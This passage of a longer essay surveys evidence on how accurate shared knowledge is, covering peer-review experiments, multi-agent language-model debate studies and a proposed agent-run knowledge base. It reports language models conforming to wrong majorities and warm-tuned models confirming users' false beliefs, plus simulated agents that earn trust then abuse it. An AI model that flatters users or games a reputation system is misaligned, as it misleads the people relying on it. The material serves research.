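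We should not give the written rules too much credit for Wikipedia's accuracy. Croatian Wikipedia had broadly the same policies on civility, sources and neutrality as English Wikipedia, yet its articles on the war were far worse. The two sites differ in many other ways, including size, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause. The Wikimedia Foundation could learn more from an experiment that gave extra moderation to randomly chosen subject areas and had experts check a sample of sentences from all areas a year later. If the areas with extra moderation kept more editors but contained just as many errors, civility would still be worth having, though we should not expect it to make articles more accurate.

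## What does peer review catch, and what does it let through?

Wikipedia can only be as accurate as the publications its editors cite, and they trust peer-reviewed articles more than almost any other source. When the Arbitration Committee tightened the rules for writing about the history of Jews in Poland, it favoured such articles over newspapers and websites. An editor who cites a peer-reviewed article relies on the few researchers who read the manuscript before a journal or conference accepted it.

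Those reviewers consider whether the question is worth asking, whether the methods could answer it and whether the conclusions follow. Then they recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. Journals rarely pay them. In a trial at the BMJ, a medical journal, reviewers spent just under two hours on each paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016). That leaves no time to repeat an experiment, and reviewers seldom open the data or rerun the analysis. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2021 review form from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which asked reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Only the top rating describes a reviewer who checked the mathematics and other details carefully, and the bottom three describe one who did not.

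How directly a reviewer can check the facts depends on the paper. A reviewer can test a mathematical claim by working through the proof and looking for invalid steps, but has only the researchers' account of a drug trial. If the researchers invented the patients competently, the manuscript will look just like an honest one. A careful reader could spot many other mistakes in the manuscript itself, and journals have planted some of these to measure how many reviewers catch.

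### Planted errors

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal a made-up report of a migraine treatment trial, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors, and 68 per cent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two.

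The BMJ then tested whether training would help. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomised trials, disguised them, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. About 600 reviewers received the first paper. One group then attended a one-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third got no training. All three groups received the second paper two to three months later, and the third paper about six months after that.

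*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. In the second, the untrained group found 2.13, the workshop group 2.96 and the home-study group 3.14. In the third, the untrained group found 2.71, and the differences between groups were no longer significant after adjusting for each group's initial performance. More than 80 per cent of trained reviewers had expected the training to improve their reviews. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which covers ten trials, concludes that training may make little or no difference to the quality of peer review, though most of the evidence is weak.

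Training did have a lasting effect on reviewers' recommendations. On the second paper, 92 per cent of the home-study group recommended rejection, compared with 76 per cent of the untrained group, and the gap was just as wide on the third. Rejection was the right recommendation for all three papers. Because the trial included no sound papers, it could not show whether the trained reviewers had become better at recognising bad papers or just more inclined to reject any paper, which would have reduced recall, in the sense used earlier.

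The error counts probably understate reviewers' ability. Times Higher Education printed a letter from someone who had unknowingly taken part in one of the BMJ's tests. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more. That is a sensible way to treat a hopeless paper, but it counts as finding only three errors. A good paper with one serious mistake is more worrying, because the reviewer has to find that particular mistake. In the BMJ's papers, the error that reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how patients were allocated to treatments. Fewer than 40 per cent of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection noticed it.

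Journals normally use more than one reviewer, but this helps less than we might hope. Suppose each reviewer finds 2.6 of nine errors on average. If all the errors are equally easy to spot and the reviewers work independently, three reviewers will together find nearly six. Now suppose each reviewer has a two-thirds chance of spotting each of three fairly obvious errors, and a one-in-ten chance of spotting each of the other six. The average reviewer still finds 2.6, but three reviewers together find only about 4.5, because they often find the same obvious ones.

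Reviewers also look harder for errors when they dislike a paper's result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the trial had found an effect. Reviewers of the no-effect version detected more errors, gave the identical methods lower marks and were less likely to recommend publication. This is one reason some journals now review a study's plan before there are any results.

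### A paper that nobody should have accepted

The journalist John Bohannon tested journals rather than individual reviewers. *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013) describes how he wrote a paper about a supposed wonder drug extracted from a lichen and sent 304 versions of it to open-access journals. The named author, Ocorrafoo Cobange, and his institute did not exist. Bohannon made the experiments so flawed that the results were meaningless, and he thought anyone with more than school chemistry should have noticed.

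A *Science* reporter sent fake papers to hundreds of open-access journals to see whether they would accept them. By the time his article went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). Of the other 49, 29 seemed abandoned by their owners and 20 were still considering it. infoDOCKET's *Scholarly Publishing* (2013) reports that only 36 journals sent back reviewers' comments that identified the flaws, and 16 of those accepted the paper anyway, so journals don't always act on the errors their reviewers find.

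Of these journals that reached a decision, 62 per cent accepted a worthless paper. By Bayes' rule, even if they would have accepted every sound paper they received, acceptance would multiply the odds that a paper was sound, rather than as bad as Bohannon's, by only 1/0.62, or about 1.6.

This limit does not apply to scientific journals in general. Bohannon took 121 of his 304 targets only from a librarian's list of publishers suspected of taking fees without doing proper reviews, and another 16 were on both that list and a respectable directory. The biologist Björn Brembs objected that Bohannon had sent nothing to subscription journals, so the results cannot show that open access is to blame. PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, rejected the paper and was the only one to raise its possible ethical problems. Many of the others may not have asked any reviewer to read it. If so, the test is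 less useful for judging reviewers than for judging the label "peer-reviewed", which a journal can print on its website without doing any reviewing.

### Are polite reviews better?

Most journals keep reviewers' names secret. Some editors have hoped that reviewers who had to sign their reports would be more polite and more careful, and three randomised trials have tested this. In Godlee's planted-error experiment, some reviewers had to sign. In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) sent each of 125 real BMJ submissions to two reviewers and asked one of them, chosen at random, to be named to the authors. Walsh and colleagues ran a similar trial at a psychiatry journal in 2000. In the two later trials, editors scored the reviews without knowing which reviewers had agreed to be named.

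| Trial | What the researchers measured | Anonymous reviewers | Named reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee, 1998 | Weaknesses mentioned, out of 8 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| van Rooyen and colleagues, 1999 | Quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.09 |
| Walsh and colleagues, 2000 | Quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.14 | 3.35 |
| Walsh and colleagues, 2000 | Tone, from 1 to 5 | 4.27 | 4.51 |

Only the differences in the psychiatry trial were statistically significant. Named reviewers there were more courteous and wrote somewhat better reviews, but the gain in quality was about half the 0.4 points that both teams had decided in advance would matter to an editor. The named reviewers also took longer (2.05 hours against 1.65) and recommended rejection less often (18 per cent against 33). All the reviewers in that trial had agreed beforehand to be named if chosen, which may partly explain why the results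 differ from the BMJ's.

Editors scored reviews on things like whether they discussed the study's methods and backed up their comments with examples, so the quality scores don't measure accuracy. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a review could score well and still be mistaken. Of the three trials, only Godlee's counted errors, and signing made no significant difference there.

Godlee (2002), in *Making Reviewers Visible*, nevertheless argues for signed reviews, mainly because they are fairer. Reviewers usually know who wrote the paper, and she thinks people who judge others should be accountable for their judgments. She also cites a 1990 study in which signed reviews were more courteous and constructive but no better overall. Her case for signing is good even if signed reviews don't catch more mistakes.

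Perhaps journals could reward good reviews directly if people can recognise them, but padding a review can raise its rating. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) lengthened ten NeurIPS 2022 reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding any substance, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73. The largest effect was on whether the review "covers all the required aspects", although both versions covered the same ones.

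The researchers who wrote the papers were even worse judges. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews in which an author had received one favourable and one unfavourable review of the same paper. The two reviews were similar in length, and other people had rated them about equally. The authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average.

Ratings of reviews still contain some information. In an earlier experiment that Goldberg and colleagues describe, editors rated reviews of a fictitious paper with known flaws, and they tended to give higher ratings to reviews that had found more of the flaws. But a journal that rewarded highly rated reviews would also reward padding. Length may also help explain why signing sometimes seems to improve quality. At one publisher where signing is optional, signed reviews were 15 per cent longer, according to *The academic impact of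 Open Science* (2025).

### Two committees, one paper

When accuracy is hard to measure, reviewers' agreement with one another can serve as a substitute. NeurIPS has measured it twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back at the experiment they ran as the conference's chairs in 2014. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated it in 2021.

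| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about 50% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 15% |

So about half of the papers at the conference got in because of which committee reviewed them. For 24 of the papers in 2021, one committee unanimously wanted to accept and the other unanimously wanted to reject.

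Much of this disagreement had little to do with whether the papers were correct. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the senior reviewers of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48 per cent of the responses, they said the paper had been a borderline case with no real disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how harsh each reviewer was, came from personal opinion. Reviewers have to judge novelty and interest as well as rigour, and reasonable people differ about what is new or interesting, so Cortes and Lawrence warn against trying to remove this subjectivity.

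Other disputes did concern accuracy. In these, one committee had found a wrong proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. In 2021 the conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, after deciding that each had a fatal flaw. We don't know how many flaws both committees missed.

For the same reason, perfect agreement would not have shown that the committees were right. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers based on how many references they contain, and so always agree but choose badly. Similarly, two real committees that never look at the data will agree about a well-written paper with invented results. Cortes and Lawrence add that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, some inconsistency may be useful, because committees then won't all reject the same kind of good paper.

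Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with an outside standard, the number of citations each paper had received seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, though, and people can cite a false result for years.

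### Invented references and machine-written reviews

Language models have since made papers and reviews easier to write and to check. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding about 100 invented references in just over 50 of the 4,841 papers it had scanned from those accepted for NeurIPS 2025. Its software flagged references it could not find online, and staff then checked them. The search was much smaller than Yin's audit of references, but these papers had all got past several reviewers at one of the most selective conferences in the field.

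About 1 per cent of papers is not many, and a false reference does not make a paper's results false. But looking up a title takes less than a minute, and if nobody on the committee did so, we have little reason to think anyone tried the slower checks on the same paper.

Some reviewers may not have read the papers at all. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, another maker of detection software, analysed about 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a similar conference, and classified 21 per cent as written entirely by AI. Nobody confirmed these cases individually, so the figure depends on how reliable the detector is. It also doesn't measure the quality of the reviews, since a model may catch a faulty equation that a tired reviewer would miss. But a model can produce 755 polite words as easily as 268, and the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues suggests that many people would judge the longer review to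 be better.

Models can also do some of the checking that reviewers skip. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Federico Bianchi and colleagues used a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5 to search published machine-learning papers for objective mistakes in formulas, calculations, figures and tables. The checker reported an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper for NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 for NeurIPS 2025. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. If that rate holds for all the 2025 papers, the average one contains nearly five real mistakes, mostly minor, that its reviewers missed or let pass.

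Checking a paper's numbers comes closer to ground-truth verification than an ordinary review does, but the checker works from the paper alone. The checker can catch a wrong total in a column of figures but cannot tell whether anyone took the measurements.

### What reviewers are good for

Defenders of peer review say it improves papers even when it fails to catch false ones. Steven Goodman and colleagues tested this in 1994 by having experts assess 111 manuscripts before and after review and editing at *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The reporting improved on 33 of 34 points, including how well the papers discussed their own limitations. The study can't separate the reviewers' contribution from the editors'. Cochrane found that emailing reviewers reminders to use reporting checklists probably made almost no difference to how complete the published reports were. Still, other people can check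 a paper more easily if it describes its methods and weaknesses.

The prospect of review may also discourage people from submitting weak work. This is hard to measure because nobody counts the papers that are never submitted, but the 2021 experiment at NeurIPS offers indirect evidence. Authors could withdraw a paper after seeing the first reviews, and they did so 45 per cent more often when one committee was reviewing it than when two were. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that this is because a paper with two committees had two chances of acceptance. Authors therefore seem to respond to their chances once they have seen some criticism. Before that, they tend to be too optimistic. The typical author put the chance of acceptance at about 70 per cent, when the conference accepted about a quarter of submissions. Rejection also often sends a paper elsewhere. More than a third of the papers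 that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good journals or conferences.

The strongest defence of peer review seems to be that nobody designed it to certify that papers are true. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to judge originality, clarity and significance as well as quality, and its committees choose which papers to present to an audience. It would be unfair to blame them for not repeating experiments when nobody asked them to. But then it is a mistake for readers to take "peer-reviewed" to mean "correct", or for a program to label every peer-reviewed article "authoritative".

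Godlee thought in 2002 that journals encouraged this mistake. She wanted them to give up formal review before publication, partly because it offered "false reassurances about the reliability of what is published". Instead, readers would comment openly after publication and researchers would correct their papers. More people would then have a chance to notice an error, but whether they did would depend on who read the paper, as it did with Zhemao's silver mine.

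## Does discussion make groups of language models more accurate?

The kind of open discussion that Godlee wanted for papers is easy to run with language models. A program can have five copies of a model read and answer one another's messages within seconds. Researchers can also give the copies thousands of questions with known answers and count how often discussion improved their answers.

The usual procedure, *multi-agent debate*, has four steps:

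1. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasoning.
2. The program shows each agent the others' answers, usually with their reasoning.
3. Each agent answers again, and may keep or change its answer.
4. After one or more rounds of steps 2 and 3, the program takes the most common answer as the group's.

Yilun Du and colleagues (2023) made the method popular with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Debate between three copies of the model then behind ChatGPT raised accuracy on school maths problems from 77 per cent for a single agent to 85 per cent. But three agents that voted without talking reached 81 per cent, so about half of the gain did not need a discussion. Each test had only about 100 questions, so the four-point difference between debate and voting could easily be luck. Debate had a much clearer lead on arithmetic, where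 it scored 82 per cent against 69 per cent for voting.

### Voting without talking

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with a plain vote on seven standard sets of test questions. They used five copies of a small model and tried several forms of debate, with two, three or five rounds.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
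| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate usually beat a single agent, but voting alone did better than debate. With Qwen, voting's lead came almost entirely from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99 per cent of the time and the best form of debate 76 per cent. Without arithmetic, the two were level with Qwen at about 73 per cent, but voting still led by about two percentage points with Llama.

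### Why talking may not change the average

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each is right with probability 3/5, or 0.6. If k of them answer correctly in the first round, everyone's weight on the right answer becomes 3 + k out of a total of 10:

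| Right answers in round one | Chance of this | Each agent's new probability of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |

On average three agents are right, so the average new probability is (3 + 3)/10, which is 0.6 again. Some groups move towards the truth and others move away from it, and the two effects cancel exactly. This makes the probability a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present one.

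A majority vote of the five agents is still more accurate than one agent, at 68.3 per cent in the first round compared with 60 per cent. After a round of discussion, the majority's accuracy falls slightly to 66.7 per cent, because agents that have all seen the same answers are more likely to be wrong on the same questions.

The proof requires that each agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it listens to. This holds for identical agents that all see one another. A more questionable assumption is that agents respond only to how many others gave each answer, so a right answer has as much influence as a wrong one. Advocates of debate expect sound arguments to be more convincing than faulty ones, a possibility the model leaves out. The theorem therefore shows that debate can improve the agents' average accuracy only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. If the agents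 in the example gave right answers one and a half times as much weight as wrong ones, their average probability of being right would rise from 0.6 to about 0.65 in one round.

Two later papers prove that such an advantage produces an upward drift. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents give more weight to answers that others state confidently, which helps if confident answers are right more often than the rest. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the drift comes from training that makes an agent's criticism of what it reads favour the right answer.

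Confidence may be a weak guide to accuracy, though. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had Qwen agents debate hard maths problems and state how confident they were. By the end, the agents were 97.9 per cent confident on average and right 56.1 per cent of the time. They were only 2.4 points more confident when right than when wrong.

Choi and colleagues also tested a debate in which the program stopped agents from changing their answers once they had answered correctly. After five rounds, average accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with 71 per cent in an ordinary debate. The program could do this only because it had the answer key. When it instead nudged agents towards the majority's answer, which needs no key, they reached 76 per cent, about a percentage point less than if they had voted at the start.

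### A second opinion or a second look?

An agent that changes its answer after reading other agents' answers might have changed it anyway when asked again. To test for this, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o. When the copies disagreed on a question, the researchers asked each one again in three separate ways: without the others' answers, with their answers, and with their answers and reasoning.

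Agents that reconsidered alone changed their answers 37 per cent of the time. The group's vote was right on 76.22 per cent of all the questions at first, and on 77.35 per cent both after the agents reconsidered alone and after they debated with a full exchange of reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected the vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57 per cent more text.

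This looks very like a martingale, but right answers were somewhat more persuasive than wrong ones. Hao and colleagues looked at agents that had kept their answer when asked again alone, and adjusted for how many others agreed with them. Wrong agents that could see a right answer switched to it about 33 per cent of the time, while right agents switched to a wrong answer about 24 per cent of the time. The benefit was limited because, for 49 per cent of the wrong agents, none of the others had the right answer.

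The number of agents giving an answer mattered more than whether the answer was right. In another test, the researchers chose what the four other agents appeared to say. Agents ended up right 14 per cent of the time when one of the four appeared to give the right answer, 61 per cent when two did, and 89 per cent when three did.

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran the same kind of comparison with groups of ten small agents, and debate did worse than private revision. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Qwen groups were right 60.7 per cent of the time after debating and 66.7 per cent after each agent had revised its answer alone. On hard maths problems, the figures were 58.8 and 61.0 per cent, and agents that saw reasoning about unrelated problems did better than either, with 63.2 per cent. For Llama, the differences between debate and private revision were not statistically significant.

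Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways in which communication did harm:

- **Conformity.** Agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round, up to 85.5 per cent of the time.
- **Fragility.** Reading other agents' reasoning unsettled an agent that had been right. On the maths problems, agents running on a model called Ministral gave up correct answers 70 per cent of the time.
- **Lost answers.** The vote rejected a right answer that somebody in the group had given. On the multiple-choice questions, at least one Llama agent was right 69.3 per cent of the time, but the group was right only 45.0 per cent of the time.

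The figure for fragility is probably too high. The maths test cut answers off at 350 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of Ministral's poor performance to this limit. Some of the answers counted as lost may also have been lucky guesses, because at least one of ten agents guessing at random among four options would be right 94 per cent of the time.

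### Right to wrong, and wrong to right

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) report the most favourable of these counts in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. They ran 6,525 debates, each among three copies of one open model, usually a small one. Discussion turned a wrong majority into a right one 804 times and did the opposite 251 times, which raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

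Some of this gain comes from debate breaking ties, and picking one of the tied answers at random would have been nearly as accurate. When three agents started with three different answers, the researchers' program picked one alphabetically. In a follow-up, the researchers recorded such groups as undecided and compared debate with private revision. If undecided groups count as wrong, debate was 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate than private revision. If they get the credit they would earn on average by picking one of their answers at random, the results range from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points against it.

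The follow-up also included eleven tests of models that reason at length before they answer. Accuracy rose in ten of them and stayed the same in the other. Yet the published counts add up to 322 majorities that went from right to wrong and 281 that went from wrong to right. The improvement must therefore have come from groups that started without a majority.

| Experiment | What changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
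|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Answers of agents that did not change when asked again alone, after seeing others' answers | 295 | 349 |
| Hao and colleagues | Group votes, debate compared with reconsidering alone | 107 | 107 |
| Li, Liu and Yuen, main debates | Majorities, with ties broken alphabetically | 251 | 804 |
| Li, Liu and Yuen, reasoning models | Majorities, with ties left undecided | 322 | 281 |

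These counts depend partly on how often a group is right before discussion, since a group that is usually wrong has more answers to correct and fewer to spoil. Li, Liu and Yuen give an example with the model GLM-4.6 and 200 questions. Debate spoiled 6 of 152 right majorities, or 4 per cent, and corrected 5 of 48 wrong ones, or 10 per cent. At those rates, debate improves accuracy only if the group starts out right less than about 73 per cent of the time. This group's accuracy fell from 76 per cent to 75.5.

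The rates change as models get better. When the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b thought for longer before answering, debate turned fewer right majorities wrong (33 instead of 43) and corrected fewer wrong ones (49 instead of 78). Debate still raised accuracy, but by 2.4 points instead of about 4. The strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently, since most of these experiments used smaller or older models.

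The effect of debate also depends on the type of question. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups of three agents, each a different combination of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. After two rounds of debate, six of the ten groups had improved on school maths problems, but all ten had become less accurate on common-sense questions, by between 0.8 and 8 points. This may be because agents can check the arithmetic in each other's answers but have little way to check a plausible claim about everyday life. Across all the tests, agents changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

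### Are agreeable agents more accurate?

A knowledge base that requires civility regulates tone. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested the effects of tone. Groups of two or three agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 models, discussed 50 opinion questions. At each turn, an agent was told to look for common ground, told to challenge the other agent's position, or given no instruction about tone.

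Under friendly instructions, agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71 to 96 per cent of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10 to 19 per cent under hostile instructions. A separate model that read the replies without seeing these reports mostly gave the same ratings. Yet in 92 to 97 per cent of cases, agents ended with the option they had chosen before the discussion.

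Someone who read only the transcripts could therefore mistake agreement produced by a friendly instruction for real agreement, or conflict produced by a hostile one for a real dispute. Opinion questions have no right answers, so we cannot learn from the experiment which tone leads to more accurate answers.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Binwei Yao and colleagues (2025) gave debating agents different characters and measured how readily they gave in to one another. According to Wynn and colleagues' summary, the agents disagreed less as the debates went on, and this decline was associated with lower accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna add that agents which gave in to one another settled too early and were less accurate than a single agent. Agreement may not have caused the lower accuracy, since harder questions might lead agents both to waver more and to make more mistakes.

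Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained five language models to write more warmly and empathetically, then tested them on tasks such as factual and medical questions. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, so someone who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem. The models were talking to users rather than to one another, but in this experiment pleasant conduct was evidence against a claim.

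Wynn and colleagues tried to make agents put truth ahead of agreement by telling them they would earn a payoff for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce how often the agents gave up right answers, and in many cases they did so more often.

Hao and colleagues instead told agents to be more independent. They gave this instruction to the fifth of agents they predicted were most likely to adopt another agent's answer. These agents then adopted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, and their accuracy did not detectably change. The instruction worked much better when the researchers used the answer key to select agents that had started with the right answer, and accuracy rose by 14.6 points among those most at risk of losing it. Whether independence helps or harms an agent depends on whether its own answer is right, which the agent cannot learn from the instruction.

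### Do different models make different mistakes?

Copies of one model share whatever that model has learned wrongly. A group of different models might avoid this. In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, a group with one copy each of GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral improved from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent after discussion on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 per cent, so anyone who knew it was the best model would have done better to ask only that one. A group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 per cent on the same test.

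Mixing models of similar ability should work better, provided that they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examines whether they do, using more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but another company's model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

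Different models still disagree often enough to be useful. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. They ended up split two to one on 686, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, about one in four. The majority vote was right on 74.3 per cent of all the questions. Siding with the dissenter whenever the dissenter was right would have raised this to 84.3 per cent.

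Anyone who could tell when the dissenter is right would therefore gain ten points. He and colleagues first had another language model read the debates and decide, but this was less accurate than the plain vote. They then trained a small statistical program on features of the debates, such as whether the dissenter had stuck to its answer and whether it had offered new arguments. Of the program's reversals that changed whether the answer was right, 81.2 per cent replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

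This is good evidence that how agents argue can help show who is right. But the program learned which patterns to trust from debates whose right answers the researchers knew. They also used known answers to set how readily it overturned votes on each benchmark, so it probably did somewhat better than it would on new questions.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, use known answers in a similar way. They train a component that decides which agents should read which others, and reward it when the group's final answer is correct. They report better accuracy than other forms of debate, with less text. Both methods check answers against the facts during training, so they need no further checking when the agents answer a new question. But the training helps with that question only if right and wrong agents still behave as they did in training.

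### When one side knows something the other doesn't

Debate works best when it gives someone new information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models that had read a story argue for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who had not read it. People who judged these debates were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had neither the story nor a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a program checked each quotation against the story and marked the ones that appeared in it.

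In this set-up, the debaters give the judge information that reasoning alone could not supply. Five copies of a model that answer from memory have much less new information to share. Qian describes a later study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) that fits this explanation. Debate helped a weaker model judge stronger ones when the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. The results were mixed on tasks where the judge and the debaters had the same information.

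## How accurate is a knowledge base that AI agents run by rules?

A debate between language models ends once the group has an answer. A shared knowledge base also needs ways to store the answer, let other agents challenge it later, and decide whose judgment to trust. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson proposes rules that could let AI agents do most of this themselves, and tests some of the rules in a simulation.

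### How an entry gets in

Suppose an agent proposes the entry about the save command, which claims that the command replaces the old file without asking. A controlling program, which has no vote, takes the entry through these steps:

1. The program checks that the entry is in the right format, that it doesn't duplicate an existing one, and that the agent's reputation is high enough. It then notifies agents that follow the subject.
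2. If no established agent objects within a few hours, the entry becomes active, which means that it joins the knowledge base. Johnson suggests three hours for ordinary subjects and six for sensitive ones, and expects most entries to get in this way.
3. If an agent objects, reviewers can discuss the entry for a limited time, during which nobody may vote. Each reviewer then votes for, against or neutral and picks a reason from a fixed list, such as "accurate" or "unsourced". The votes stay hidden until voting closes.
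4. The program adds up the votes, giving more weight to reviewers with better reputations. A high total accepts the entry and a low one rejects it.
5. If the total falls in between, an arbiter decides. The arbiter considers whether the discussion was fair and whether reviewers dealt with all the arguments, but not whether the entry is right.

Johnson compares the arbiters to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, but the Committee punishes editors and leaves the article to everyone else. Johnson's arbiter makes a binding decision on the entry, so a judgment about procedure determines what readers will see.

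Trusted agents can dispute an active entry, which then goes to a panel of new reviewers. The program warns agents that break the rules, then limits how much they can do, then suspends them and finally bans them. It has to enforce these penalties itself because many AI agents remember nothing between sessions, so it can't count on them to learn from the penalties. It quarantines agents that merely seem to be malfunctioning, to give their operators time to repair them.

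An agent's reputation is r = α/(α + β). Both numbers start at 1, so a new agent has a reputation of 0.5. The program adds to α when other agents accept the agent's entry or when its vote matches the final decision. It adds to β when they reject its entry, when its vote goes against the decision, or when it receives a penalty.

### What the safety property promises

Johnson argues that, under these rules, no entry becomes active without passing through an authorised procedure. This safety property holds because only the controlling program can change an entry's status. It is useful because it stops an agent from writing arbitrary content into the store.

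But one of the authorised procedures activates an entry after three hours of silence. If the entry about the save command is false and no agent that follows the subject has run the command lately, the entry becomes active and the safety property still holds. Johnson also lets the people who run a knowledge base accept an entry when too few reviewers vote, on the grounds that nobody objected. None of his five design properties requires active entries to be true. Besides safety, the properties are that every entry eventually gets a decision, honest agents end up with better reputations than malicious ones, reputation does not become too concentrated, and few innocent agents receive serious penalties.

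### The simulation

Johnson's evidence on accuracy comes mainly from a simulation of 100 agents and 1,000 entries, which he ran 30 times for each set of rules. The agents are simple programs, not language models, and each follows one of seven patterns:

| Type of agent | Moderate adversity | Heavy adversity | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40 | 25 | Votes according to the entry's true quality |
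| Lazy | 15 | 10 | Approves everything |
| Malicious | 10 | 20 | Manipulates votes |
| Broken | 10 | 10 | Fails from time to time |
| Strategic | 10 | 15 | Exploits the rules without breaking them |
| Sycophantic | 10 | 10 | Copies the reviewer with the best reputation |
| Adaptive | 5 | 10 | Earns trust, then abuses it |

Each entry has a quality score between 0 and 1, and precision is the share of active entries that score at least 0.7.

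| Rules | Precision, moderate adversity | Precision, heavy adversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Without discussion | 0.825 | 0.803 |
| Without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Without hidden votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| One agent with a high reputation decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| No rules, everything accepted | 0.509 | 0.430 |

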